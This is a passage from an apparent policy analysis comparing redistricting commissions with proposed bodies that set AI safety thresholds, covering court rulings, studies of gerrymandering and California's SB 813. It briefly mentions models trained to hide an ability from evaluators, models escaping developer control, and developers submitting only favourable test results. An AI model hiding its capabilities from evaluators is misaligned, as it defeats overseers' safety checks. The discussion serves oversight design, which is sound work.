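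Opponents of Proposition 4 also tried to repeal it by initiative. They had to meet a signature quota in 26 of the state's 29 Senate districts, and after spending millions of dollars they fell 259 signatures short (Gehrke, 2026). The legislature has created new three-judge panels to hear challenges to state laws, and the plaintiffs who defended Proposition 4 are disputing the panels. Justice Michael Menssen, who may hear that dispute, signed the repeal petition, but the Utah Supreme Court decided in December 2026 that his signature didn't disqualify him (Gehrke, 2026, *Justice will not be disqualified from case over signing petition*).

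Voters banned partisan gerrymandering in 2018 but did not elect members of Congress under a map chosen by a court to enforce the ban until 2026. They won in court, but the legislature got to use its own map for two elections. A threshold body in the same position would do worse, because a legislature that unlawfully suspended an AI threshold for four years would exempt several generations of models from it.

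A state can also protect a law that isn't part of its constitution. In 1998, Arizona's voters amended the state constitution so that the legislature can change a voter-approved law only by a three-quarters vote, and only to further the law's purpose. A state initiative could protect a threshold body from the legislature in a similar way. There is no national initiative, though, and a federal constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If Congress created a threshold body by statute, a later Congress could abolish it with a simple majority and the president's signature.

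### Commissions in the redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026

Constitutional protection stops legislators from acting alone. After Texas redrew its congressional map in 2025, California's Democratic legislators wanted to respond, but the state constitution gave the commission the power to draw California's map. The legislators had to ask the voters, and about eleven weeks later, in November 2025, roughly 64% voted to use the legislature's map until after the 2030 election. The commission kept its power over state legislative maps.

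Virginia's voters gave similar permission on 21 April 2026, but a court took it away. They approved a constitutional amendment letting the General Assembly replace the congressional map, by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393 in the unofficial count reported by The Highland County Press. The state's delegation had six Democrats and five Republicans, and the new map would probably have given Democrats the advantage in ten of the 11 districts.

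On 8 May the Supreme Court of Virginia struck the amendment down, 4–3. Virginia's legislature must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election for the House of Delegates in between. It had first passed this one on 31 October 2025, four days before election day but after early voting had begun. The majority held that this was too late, according to JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment*. The three dissenters thought a vote before election day was soon enough. The maps the court had imposed in 2021, after the commission deadlocked, therefore stayed in force for 2026.

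Virginia's slow amendment procedure kept the existing map in place. If the legislature could have sent an amendment straight to voters, as California's did, the new map would probably have taken effect. The protection was partly luck, because if the legislature had started a few weeks earlier, it would have satisfied even the majority's reading of the rule.

In Colorado, a Democratic-aligned group sought a change that could have led to a map favouring Democrats in seven of the eight districts. The state's supreme court unanimously blocked it in mid-2026. Conservative groups then backed Amendment 86, which would have required both the commission and the supreme court to approve any mid-decade map, and would have banned changes designed to help a party. Stella reports that the Democratic Party called the amendment an attempt to "disarm Colorado". It won 47% of the vote in November, short of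 the 55% it needed.

The commission still exists and will draw the next regular map in 2031, so that result should not be read as a vote against it. Some voters may have thought the existing rules strong enough, since a court had just enforced them. Still, a majority declined to put stricter limits on the state while other states were redrawing their maps.

### Why voters suspend a commission they support

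A voter can prefer fair maps everywhere and still vote for an unfair one at home. Every House seat that Texas moves to the Republicans affects who controls a chamber that also makes laws for California. Both sides had a point in the dispute over Virginia's new map. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans called it unfair to the state's voters, while Democrats argued that it made the national contest fairer by offsetting Republican gerrymanders elsewhere.

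Suppose two states are dominated by different parties, and each can gain its dominant party five House seats by gerrymandering. Suppose also that a typical voter in each state's dominant party values a fair map at home as much as three seats. The table shows how well each combination of maps serves that voter, measured in seats.

| | The other state keeps its commission | The other state gerrymanders |
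|---|---|---|
| Own state keeps its commission | 3 | −2 |
| Own state gerrymanders | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the other state does, the voter is better off by the equivalent of two seats if their own state gerrymanders. But if both states gerrymander, the seat gains cancel out and voters in both lose their fair maps, so each ends up with a payoff of 0 instead of 3. Only a voter who values a fair map at more than five seats would keep the commission regardless of the other state's choice.

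Real voters seem less willing to gerrymander than the voters in the table, who would do it even unprovoked. California didn't override its commission until Texas redrew its map. People may care more about losing seats than about gaining them, or they may think gerrymandering is fair only as retaliation.

The temptation also depends on how many seats a gerrymander wins. A party that spreads its voters thinly to win more districts can lose several of them in a bad year. In November 2026 Democrats won several districts that Republicans had redrawn to help themselves (Lopez, 2026, *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses*). In Utah the vote was so close that the Republicans' old map might have cost them another seat (Alberty, 2026, *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state*). If the voters in the table expected a gain of only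 two seats, they would keep their commission. But legislators and voters have to decide before the election, when the gain may look larger than it turns out to be.

### An agreement between states

In *Mutually Assured Democracy*, LeRoy proposes changing the choice that voters face. He argued in 2024, before Texas redrew its map, that reform in single states had stalled because neither legislators nor voters want to give the other party seats and get nothing in return. Under an interstate compact, a formal agreement between states, a Democratic state would give up its advantage only if a Republican state did the same. Voters would then choose between 3 and 0 in the table.

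The compact could take two forms. In the simpler one, each state would set up its own commission, and when one state adopted a commission, that would trigger the creation of a similar one in the other. In the more ambitious one, a single commission would draw the maps for all the member states. LeRoy limits the proposal to congressional maps, partly because it would attract more political support if legislators didn't have to give up control of their own districts.

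The Constitution bars states from making compacts without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has long exempted agreements that don't increase the members' power at the expense of the federal government or other states. LeRoy argues that a redistricting compact would be exempt because each member would keep the same number of House seats. He also wants states to join by amending their own constitutions. A state could still withdraw, but in nearly every state the legislature would first need the voters' approval.

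Events since then have made the diagnosis more convincing and the safeguard less so. California's commission was already in the state constitution, but voters suspended its congressional map anyway in response to a gerrymander in Texas, which a compact between the two states would have prevented. But that compact would not restrain Florida, and a party losing seats there would soon ask why its voters in California should stay bound. The states with the most seats to offer may also be the least willing to join. Texas has no statewide initiative, so its legislators would have to propose the amendment themselves.

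### Rivalry over AI thresholds

Strict AI thresholds expose a company or a country to the same kind of pressure. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful ones. A government could reason the same way about its own industry. If a threshold delayed American models by six months while foreign rivals kept releasing theirs, some members of Congress would be persuaded that the threshold body was eroding the country's lead.

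Screening for conflicts of interest can exclude a developer's shareholder who wants a lenient threshold for private reasons, but it wouldn't remove all pressure to loosen the threshold. A member with no stake in any company might sincerely conclude that a strict threshold makes the world less safe if it only moves development elsewhere. The legislature that created the body could conclude the same thing and suspend it, much as California's voters suspended a map drawn by a commission whose independence few of them disputed.

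The number of House seats is fixed, so a state that binds itself helps the other party. An AI disaster, however, could harm people in every country, so a strict threshold can be worth having even if no other country adopts one. Suppose two countries each host two developers that can build a dangerous model, and each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 4% a year. If one country's threshold cuts its developers' risk to 0.2% each, the total falls to about 2.4%. If the other country does the same, it falls to about 0.8%.

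The result depends on how the other two developers respond. If they win customers from the careful ones, grow faster and take more chances, their risk might rise to 1.8% each. The total would then be back at 4%, and the country would have delayed its own industry without reducing the risk. Whether unilateral strictness reduces risk is therefore an empirical question, and companies that would prefer a lenient threshold have a reason to say it doesn't. A threshold body should probably have to estimate this effect openly instead of leaving it to the developers' lobbyists.

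A government with a large market also has leverage that a redistricting commission lacks. California's commission can't draw districts in Texas, but a government can apply its threshold to every model sold within its borders, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company would have to comply or give up those customers. This works best against companies that want to sell there, and it does nothing about a model that a foreign government uses only for its own purposes.

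Two other differences make rivalry over AI worse. A state that loses seats to a gerrymander can redraw its own map before the next election, but a developer that falls behind may not catch up, especially if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Cheating is also harder to detect in AI. Anyone can see that Texas has a new map, but a rival developer's published threshold may look strict while its tests are easy or its safeguards weak. A government that agreed to match another's thresholds would therefore need some right of inspection to check that the other was complying.

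LeRoy's trigger could still be useful. A state could pass a strict threshold that took effect only when, say, three other large states had passed the same one, so that none of them was bound before the others. Countries could do something similar by treaty. But a trigger postpones all protection until the last necessary partner joins, which is a serious drawback if a strict threshold would have done some good by itself.

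### What Congress may delegate

A federal threshold body would need Congress to give it power over private companies, and the Constitution limits how Congress can do that. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave decisions to an agency only if the law supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

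In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court declined to make the test much stricter. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay for the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contribution every quarter, using projections from a private non-profit company. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given its power to tax to the FCC, which had then given it to a private body.

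The Court upheld the scheme 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law specified whom the FCC must help and with what kinds of service, and required it to raise an amount "sufficient" for that purpose, which ruled out raising much more or much less. The private company could make projections because the FCC kept the final decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, objected that Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap for what was in effect a tax.

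On this reasoning, Congress wouldn't have to write test scores into law. The Supreme Court settled in 2001 that Congress can tell the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" and leave the numbers to the agency. A law requiring a threshold body to keep the risk of mass deaths from AI below a stated level would be much more precise. The law should also state plainly that the body may block a release. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and whether to ban a leading AI model could well be such a question.

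Private testing is legally secure as long as public officials decide what follows from the results. The independent verification organisations in the federal proposals could measure a model and recommend a result, as the non-profit company does for the FCC. Letting developers vote on binding thresholds would be much riskier. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It objected strongly to giving public power to private parties whose interests may conflict with those of their competitors. Giving developers a non-voting seat, like the industry seats on the Food and Drug Administration's drug committees, avoids this problem.

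### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

*Trump v. Slaughter* is a bigger obstacle to independence than the delegation cases. The June 2026 ruling lets the president dismiss federal trade commissioners at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case on which Congress had relied when it created dozens of independent commissions. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution places all executive power in the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it. According to a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, an agency exercises that power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". By that standard, a body that forbids companies to release their products plainly exercises executive power.

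Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed to independent commissions going back to 1887 and asked why the Federal Reserve alone should keep its protection. Congress couldn't simply place a body that sets AI safety thresholds within the Federal Reserve. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Court wrote that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

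Congress can still impose quorum and supermajority rules on a threshold body, but a president who wanted no thresholds could exploit them by dismissing enough members to leave the body unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. If the law allowed models to be released until the body decided otherwise, a few dismissals would have the same effect as repealing the law. If the law banned release until the body approved a model, the same dismissals would block new releases, and the president would have a strong reason to appoint replacements.

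Congress could also protect the decision without relying on job protection for the members. It could write the acceptable level of risk into the statute. A president couldn't change that level by replacing members, although loyal appointees could still choose an easy test for meeting it. Or Congress could make the body advisory and attach consequences to its advice, as it did from 1990 with a commission on closing military bases. The commission sent the president a list, which he could accept or reject only as a whole, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress voted it down within 45 days. Members of such a commission may be safer from dismissal because they only recommend, though the Court has not settled the point. A president could still reject a package of AI thresholds, but would have to do so openly and lose the popular parts too.

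Because *Slaughter* leaves state officials alone, a state body is now the closer match to Arizona's commission for protecting members from dismissal.

### Federal pre-emption of state thresholds

A state body's weakness is that Congress can override it. Federal law prevails over state law, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject even if it sets no standard of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court might strike one down if it finds that the law conflicts with a federal statute or burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

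The commerce objection looks weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The Court declined to strike down the ban merely because out-of-state producers had to change their methods. A threshold for AI models sold in California would raise a similar question. A state rule controlling what developers do with unreleased models in other states would be harder to defend.

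Congress can also override redistricting commissions, because the Elections Clause lets it replace state rules for congressional elections. It could end the rivalry between states without an interstate compact by banning gerrymandering nationwide. In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have required independent commissions in every state, but it failed in the Senate. Federal AI legislation could likewise set a minimum standard, which would protect a state with strict AI rules from being undercut by others, or a maximum, which would void any state requirements that went further.

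Car emissions rules show how insecure a middle course between state and federal control can be. For decades the Clean Air Act has let California set stricter standards than the federal ones if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, and other states may adopt them. But in 2025 Congress passed resolutions revoking three of the waivers, and California is contesting those resolutions. An interstate compact on AI could be a little more secure if Congress approved it, because approval can give a compact the force of federal law. But a Congress willing to approve strict thresholds for several states might as well adopt them for the whole country.

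### Answering to voters

Insulating a decision from legislators also insulates it from the people who elect them. In *How Independent is Too Independent?*, Torchinsky and Polio, election lawyers whose firm often represents Republicans, raise this objection. They argue that a government's legitimacy depends on the consent of the governed, which voters express mainly by keeping officials or voting them out. Nobody can vote out a redistricting commissioner. Torchinsky and Polio add that even federal agencies have leaders the president can dismiss, while most state commissions lack such a check.

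They therefore rank the commissions almost in reverse order of independence. They consider Michigan's, California's and Arizona's especially unaccountable, and they approve of Arkansas's, which consists of three elected officials. The Arkansas example has some merit, because voters elect all three officials statewide and no district map can protect them. But voters choose a governor for many reasons, so a governor can lose few votes over a gerrymander and still gain a good deal for the party.

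The objection is much weaker where legislators draw their own districts, because the map makes them harder to vote out. Supporters of Utah's Proposition 4 told voters in a 2018 pamphlet, which Petersen quotes, that "Voters should choose their representatives, not vice versa." Ginsburg made the same argument in 2015. On this view, a commission makes legislators accountable to voters again but gives up direct accountability for the map.

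Defenders can also point out that voters created many of the commissions and can take their powers away, as California's did in 2025. But this is a crude check, because it needs either a willing legislature or an expensive petition, and voters can't use it to correct a single bad district. Public hearings, published reasons and court review allow closer supervision, though none of them gives the public the final decision. Torchinsky and Polio themselves conclude that if states are going to have commissions, they should design them to be more accountable.

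Drawing district maps lets legislators choose their own voters, whereas setting a lenient AI threshold doesn't make them harder to remove. The usual reason for taking a decision away from elected officials therefore doesn't apply to AI thresholds. This is a good reason for legislators to vote on the acceptable level of risk, and for the body that sets thresholds to be independent mainly in how it applies that level to particular models.

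At the federal level, *Slaughter* already provides the check that Torchinsky and Polio found missing from the redistricting commissions. If the president can dismiss the members of an AI commission, voters can hold the president responsible for the thresholds it sets. But the thresholds would be one small, technical issue in a presidential election, and the president might prefer to please an industry that promises growth before the next election.

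Proposition 4 offers a gentler form of control. It let Utah's legislature reject the commission's map after a delay and a written explanation. An AI law could similarly let legislators override a threshold by a recorded vote, held at least ten days after they published their reasons and the reply from the body that set the threshold. The override could also expire, as California's replacement map will, restoring the original threshold unless legislators voted again. Congress could repeal these conditions as easily as the threshold itself, but it would have to do so in public.

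## What commissions have achieved

Protecting a commission from legislators is worthwhile only if the commission draws better maps than they would. The best evidence suggests that strong reforms reduce partisan bias by roughly half a seat in an average state. Researchers know much less about which features of a commission cause the reduction.

### Neutral maps as a baseline

A party whose voters live mostly in cities can win few seats even without gerrymandering, because compact districts pack many of those voters together. To separate gerrymandering from geography, researchers have a computer draw thousands of maps that follow a state's rules but ignore how people vote, then compare the real map with them.

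In a hypothetical state with ten districts, two parties have equal support, but one party's voters live mostly in cities. A computer draws 1,000 neutral maps. The urban party wins three seats on 200 of them, four on 600 and five on 200, for an average of four. If the legislature's map gives that party two seats, it loses two more than geography explains, and none of the neutral maps gives it so few. Someone who only compared seats with votes would have expected five seats and put the loss at three.

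*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the congressional maps drawn after the 2020 census. The two parties' gerrymanders largely cancelled out, leaving Republicans with about two extra House seats. Geography and redistricting rules gave Republicans a further, moderate advantage.

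A neutral map can still be unfair. In the example, half the voters get 40% of the seats. A commission bound by Michigan's rule on party advantage might draw a fifth urban seat to correct this, and this method would count that as one seat of bias.

### A score for each state's procedure

*Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, 2026) uses neutral maps to estimate what reforms achieve. It records 14 features of the redistricting procedure in every state with more than one congressional district, for both the 2010 and 2020 rounds. The 87 cases include 58 different combinations of rules, 41 of which occur only once. Because so few cases are alike, the paper reduces each procedure to a single score.

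The researchers treat redistricting as a game between two parties that each want the most favourable map they can get. Bias runs from −4, the most Democratic map possible, to +4, the most Republican. The first mapmaker chooses a level of bias. Other officials may veto the map, which leads to a second attempt. If that also fails, a court or another body takes over. Opponents may also challenge the finished map in court. Where neither party controls a step, the model uses assumed probabilities. The researchers solve the game backwards from the last decision, because each player's best move depends on what would happen next.

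An earlier draft of McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2025) works through the case of Alabama, where Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship. If the governor vetoed the legislature's second map, a court would probably produce one with a Republican bias of about 0.5. The governor would therefore accept any map that favoured Republicans more than that, and the legislature could safely propose one with the maximum bias of 4. A federal voting-rights case might still undo some of the advantage, so the expected bias is 2.84 under typical assumptions.

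To compare rules rather than election winners, the researchers also solve each game as if one party held every partisan office, and call the result the maximum leeway. Michigan's maximum leeway fell from nearly 4 to about zero when a commission replaced the legislature. Utah's did not change, presumably because the legislature could still reject the new commission's maps.

The model assumes that one party's gain is the other's loss, so it can't represent a deal in which both parties protect their incumbents. Such deals are the redistricting practice that most resembles developers' shared interest in lenient AI thresholds.

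### How far maps moved

McCartan and colleagues then compared states that changed their rules with similar states that didn't. For example, if a reforming state's map moved 0.9 seats closer to the neutral baseline between the two rounds, and maps in the comparison states moved 0.3 seats closer, the estimated effect of the reform would be 0.6 seats.

The researchers estimate that a reform as strong as Michigan's would bring a state's map between 0.06 and 1.20 seats closer to the baseline (95% interval). The most biased maps of the 2020 round, in Texas and Illinois, were 1.78 and 1.57 seats from the baseline, so such a reform might remove about a third of a severe gerrymander. It would also raise the share of competitive seats in an average state from 25% to an estimated 43%, with an interval from 28% to 58%. Each seat is weighted by how close it is, so an evenly split district counts as one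 competitive seat and a 60–40 district as 0.14. The article's introduction gives lower estimates, 0.5 seats and 38%, which come from an earlier draft.

The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The interval for seats almost reaches zero. Rescaling each state's bias by how much its neutral maps vary gave an interval that included zero, and a more flexible statistical model gave smaller effects. But the same method showed almost no effect on presidential vote shares, which redistricting shouldn't change, so the main result is less likely to come from some unrelated difference between the states.

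Maximum leeway changed between the rounds in only eight states: Colorado, Michigan, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. In New Mexico, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, the change came from court cases rather than a commission. Arizona and California had commissions in both rounds, so they are unchanged states in the comparison. The study covers only congressional maps, so it omits the legislative districts that judges struck down in Michigan, and it ends before California's voters set aside their commission's map.

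McCartan and colleagues also projected what would happen if every state copied Michigan. They estimate that Democrats would gain 7.8 House seats on average, down from 22 in their 2025 draft. They call such projections exploratory, and an estimate that fell by almost two-thirds before publication deserves little weight. The comparison between types of reform seems more useful. Both versions of the paper favour Michigan's design, which gives no party a veto, over New York's and Ohio's, where partisan officials can still block or replace a map.

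### Independent and politician commissions compared

This scoring method can't show whether commission members need to be independent. In the draft's table of state procedures, the commissions of California, New Jersey and Virginia all count as nonpartisan, although legislators hold half the seats on Virginia's commission and party leaders choose most of New Jersey's members. The model also assumes that a nonpartisan commission's first map has no bias.

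Nelson's *Independent Redistricting Commissions are Associated with More Competitive Elections* does separate the two types. It covers US House elections from 1982 to 2018 and adjusts for differences between states and years and for features of each race, such as campaign spending. The odds of a competitive election, in which each party gets between 45% and 55% of the vote, were 2.25 times as high in districts drawn by independent commissions as in those drawn by legislatures. A difference of that size would raise the share of competitive elections from, for example, 10% to 20%. The odds that the party holding a seat would keep it were about half as high. That party usually wins about 94% of the time, so its success rate would fall to roughly 88%.

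After adjustments, Nelson found no statistically significant difference in the competitiveness of elections between political commissions and legislatures. This doesn't quite show that independent commissions do better than political ones. In a simpler analysis without the adjustments, political commissions also had more competitive elections than legislatures, though by a smaller margin than independent commissions.

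Other researchers found almost no benefit. Reason described a study by Henderson, Hamel and Goldzimer in which legislatures' maps were safer for incumbents than 77% of computer-drawn alternatives, compared with 75% for independent commissions' maps. Against maps proposed by members of the public, the commissions did slightly worse than the legislatures, at 76% to 71%. Nelson suggests that small samples may explain earlier findings of no effect. But Henderson and colleagues compared maps within the same state, so their result could also mean that a commission's districts are competitive mainly because of where voters live.

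The evidence on partisan bias is also mixed. *Do Redistricting Commissions Avoid Partisan Gerrymanders?* (2019) compares seven commissions' congressional maps from the 2010 round with about 10,000 computer-generated plans. It classes Arizona, California and Washington as independent, and Iowa, New Jersey, New York and Virginia as other types. Grossmann, in *Redistricting Commissions, Gerrymandering, and Their Effects*, reports that the maps of three of seven commissions, those in Arizona, New Jersey and Virginia, still showed a partisan advantage. If these are the same seven, that is one of the three independent commissions and two of the four others. Seven cases are far too few to rank the types. For the round after the 2020 census, Good Authority's *Redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do* states a more favourable conclusion in its title.

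Commissions don't seem to increase public trust in redistricting. Grossmann reports that people's confidence depends mainly on whether they like the party in power.

### Why no single rule gets the credit

Many of the states that adopted commissions are medium-sized or large and Democratic, and voters in several could bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative, so comparing them with other states can mislead. Comparing a state's maps before and after it adopted a commission can mislead too. Republicans controlled Michigan's whole government in 2011, but by 2021 the state had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. Without a commission, the two would probably have deadlocked and left the map to a court, so the 2011 gerrymander is the wrong baseline. McCartan and colleagues adjust for changes in party control, but they can't adjust for everything that makes a state ready for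 reform.

Nelson reports that the share of competitive districts in California rose from 5.2% in the decade before the commission to 14.6% afterwards. But the legislature's previous map had been unusually protective of incumbents in both parties, and in 2012 the state also introduced a primary from which the top two candidates advance regardless of party. The commission may have caused most of the increase, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that.

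Cain has the same doubt about Iowa, whose legislature has largely accepted the maps that its nonpartisan staff draw. The staff's independence may explain this, but so may the state's congenial politics, fairly uniform geography and lack of serious voting-rights disputes.

Even if researchers could isolate the effect of a whole reform, they would struggle to tell how much each part contributed. Michigan adopted a lottery, conflict-of-interest rules, bloc voting, ranked criteria and a ban on legislative vetoes all at once. McCartan and colleagues assume that two procedures with the same score have the same effect on maps, whatever rules produced the score. When they tested this by adding the individual rules to their analysis, the estimates did not change by a statistically detectable amount, but they had data from only 43 states.

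For a body that sets AI safety thresholds, this evidence gives some support to denying interested parties a veto. It offers almost no guidance on whether a lottery works better than careful appointment, or a ten-year waiting period better than a three-year one.

### Organised testimony in California

Politicians who can't join a commission can still try to influence it. ProPublica's *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission*, published in December 2011, used internal emails and memos to reconstruct one such attempt. In spring 2011, California's Democratic members of Congress met privately to agree on districts that would protect them. The commission had promised to rely on testimony from local communities, so the party's allies recruited residents, unions and community groups to ask for boundaries that suited the members, without disclosing the connection to the party.

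A consultant working for Jerry McNerney, a Democratic congressman, drew the maps for a Facebook page called OneSanJoaquin, which urged people to ask the commission to keep San Joaquin County in one district. More than a dozen people submitted the page's ready-made testimony. Although the request seemed to help Republicans, voting-rights law ruled out their preferred version of the district, and the main alternative added Democratic voters from the San Francisco Bay Area. McNerney had won by one point in 2010, and by the party's own analysis he would have won the new district by seven.

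The commissioners had little chance of tracing every such link. They received about 30,000 submissions on a budget of just over $1 million. When the money ran out, they stopped transcribing hearings. They had also chosen not to look at data on party support, against the advice of one of their mapping consultants. Commissioner Stanley Forbes found this "liberating", because they had nobody to please. But it meant they couldn't tell when a boundary that seemed neutral protected an incumbent.

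Observers disagree about how much the campaign achieved. ProPublica cited an internal projection that Democrats would gain six or seven seats, while outsiders had expected one or two at most. According to Election Law Blog, election analyst Dave Wasserman doubted that the new lines were worth that many seats but credited the commission with more compact and competitive districts. Democrats gained four seats in 2012, though the map may be only partly responsible. Common Cause pointed out that the commission had displaced incumbents from both parties and put two prominent Democrats, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, in the same district.

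In KQED's *John Myers on the Frenzy Over ProPublica's Redistricting Report*, commissioner Connie Galambos-Malloy rejected the allegations and called the process very transparent. A 2011 Los Angeles Times editorial expressed dismay at the Democrats' tactics but found "scant evidence" that they had made the process illegitimate. Zoe Lofgren, who led the state's Democratic delegation, told ProPublica that the delegation's members had the same right to comment as any other citizen.

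ProPublica makes a strong case that the party organised testimony and hid its role, but a weaker one that this changed the overall result. Grossmann's list of commissions whose maps showed a partisan advantage also doesn't include California. But a statewide test could easily miss favours to individual incumbents, because moving a safe seat from one Democrat to another doesn't change the party's total.

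### If developers supplied the evidence

A threshold body would face a subtler version of this problem, because a developer could influence it without inventing a community group. The developer could fund a university laboratory that already doubted a test for biological risk, help with the experiments and encourage the laboratory to submit the results. Even if the scientists sincerely believed what they submitted, the body would hear more from their side than it would have if funding had been neutral.

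Developers could also choose which results to submit. Suppose a company tests a model in ten different ways and gets success rates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 14%, 17% and 19% on a dangerous task. If it submits only the four lowest, all of them genuine results, the average is 5%, which is under a threshold of 8%. The average of all ten is 10%, and a capable attacker would look for the method that works 19% of the time.

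American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them in advance and report the results. A similar rule for AI tests would make missing results easier to notice. A threshold body could also require everyone who submits evidence to disclose who paid for the work, who helped write it and who provided access to the model. It would probably receive far fewer submissions than California's 30,000, so its staff could check the important ones. They should give no weight to the number of submissions on each side, especially now that anyone can use AI to write many versions of the same argument.

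California's commission refused to look at party data. A body setting AI safety thresholds could similarly avoid learning how each developer's next model was likely to score. Its members might then judge the danger more fairly, but they could also happen to set a threshold just above the score of one company's new product. To guard against this, they could choose a provisional threshold first and have separate staff check afterwards who benefits. Virginia's two court-appointed experts worked in roughly this order, considering the partisan effect of most of their districts only at the end.

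### Why a bad threshold is harder to detect

Researchers can measure a map's bias before anyone votes under it by comparing it with neutral maps generated from census figures and a short list of rules. The next election provides a further check. AI safety thresholds have no comparable baseline, because generating neutral thresholds would require first estimating how dangerous a given ability is, which is what people disagree about.

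A lack of disasters would be weak evidence that a safety threshold was set correctly. If a body means to limit the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1% a year but its threshold allows 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90%, compared with 99% under a correct threshold. After ten such years, an observer who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would still put the chance that the threshold was ten times too lenient at about 48%.

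If the body blocks a harmless model, the mistake may never come to light, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the model been released. The best evidence might come from abroad, if another developer released a similar model and no harm was reported. Even then, people might be misusing that model undetected, or might not yet have learned how to misuse it.

The method that McCartan and colleagues used would also be hard to repeat for AI thresholds. They had data from dozens of states and two rounds of maps, and still got a wide interval. A single national threshold body would have no similar bodies to be compared with, and AI would be changing quickly while the body was being studied.

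### Ways to judge a threshold body

There seems to be no established way to assess a body like this. The measures in the table are new and untested. They mostly assess how well the body works, because its effect on catastrophic risk may be impossible to observe.

| Measure | A bad sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions after incidents | The same kind of failure recurs before the body changes its threshold or test | There may be few incidents to learn from |
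| Forecasts | Outside forecasters predict models' abilities better than the body does | Forecasts of ability don't measure harm |
| Repeat tests | A second team often fails models that the first team passed | Both teams may miss the same thing |
| Planted cases | Evaluators overlook a model that someone has trained to hide an ability | Real deception may be harder to spot |
| Sampled thresholds | The chosen threshold is more lenient than nearly all those that experts' estimates imply | The estimates may be wrong |
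| Releases elsewhere | Models like those the body blocked cause no harm in other countries | Harm may be delayed or hidden |

Forecasts would produce results fastest. For instance, the body could state a 20% chance that some model will cross a given capability threshold within a year, while independent forecasters say 60%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model did cross the threshold, the body would score 0.64 and the outsiders 0.16. One forecast proves little, but 50 could show whether the body was consistently less accurate than the outsiders. Agreement with the outsiders would be weaker evidence, since everyone might be relying on the same developers' reports.

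Repeat tests need a reasonably large sample too. If a body had passed 40 models and a second team found that two of ten chosen at random should have failed, the best estimate would be eight mistaken passes among the 40, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 20. Such a small retest would still be worth doing, because even two clear mistakes might reveal a fault in the original test.

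Thresholds calculated from randomly sampled assumptions are the closest substitute for neutral maps. Before the members voted, staff could pick a random value from the experts' range for each assumption, such as the number of likely attackers, and calculate the resulting threshold. Repeating this 10,000 times would produce a spread of thresholds that no member or developer had chosen. If the members then set a threshold more lenient than 9,500 of these, they might have a good reason, but they should have to explain it. The exercise would not catch an error that all the experts shared.

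An outside auditor should calculate these measures, because a body that assessed its own work would have the same conflict of interest as the developers it replaced. The auditor should not reward the body simply for making more revisions, because its members could then look responsive by making trivial ones. Opinion polls would be of little use if people's trust in the body depended mostly on what they thought of the government, as it does with redistricting.

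## California's proposed AI standards commission, 2025 to 2026

For almost eight months of 2026, a California bill, SB 813, included a provision to create a public commission on AI safety standards. The bill became law in September without the commission. This seems to be the closest any US state has come to creating a body to set AI safety thresholds, and California also has one of the country's strictest redistricting commissions.

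The bill's author was Jerry McNerney, the former congressman who benefited from the OneSanJoaquin campaign and is now a state senator. Its sponsor was Fathom, the organisation that promotes IVOs. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often helps write it.

### Private regulators in 2025

Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The bill originally dealt with how long occupational therapists keep patient records, but he soon replaced that text with a plan for private AI regulators. His office called this a "third-way" model in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Under the model, panels of experts and academics would devise the standards.

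CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of each version of the bill. In the 2025 versions, the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not change it. Once designated, an organization could certify any AI model that met the organization's requirements.

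In the first of these versions, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could escape liability by showing that its model was certified, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. A later version weakened this protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut with evidence.

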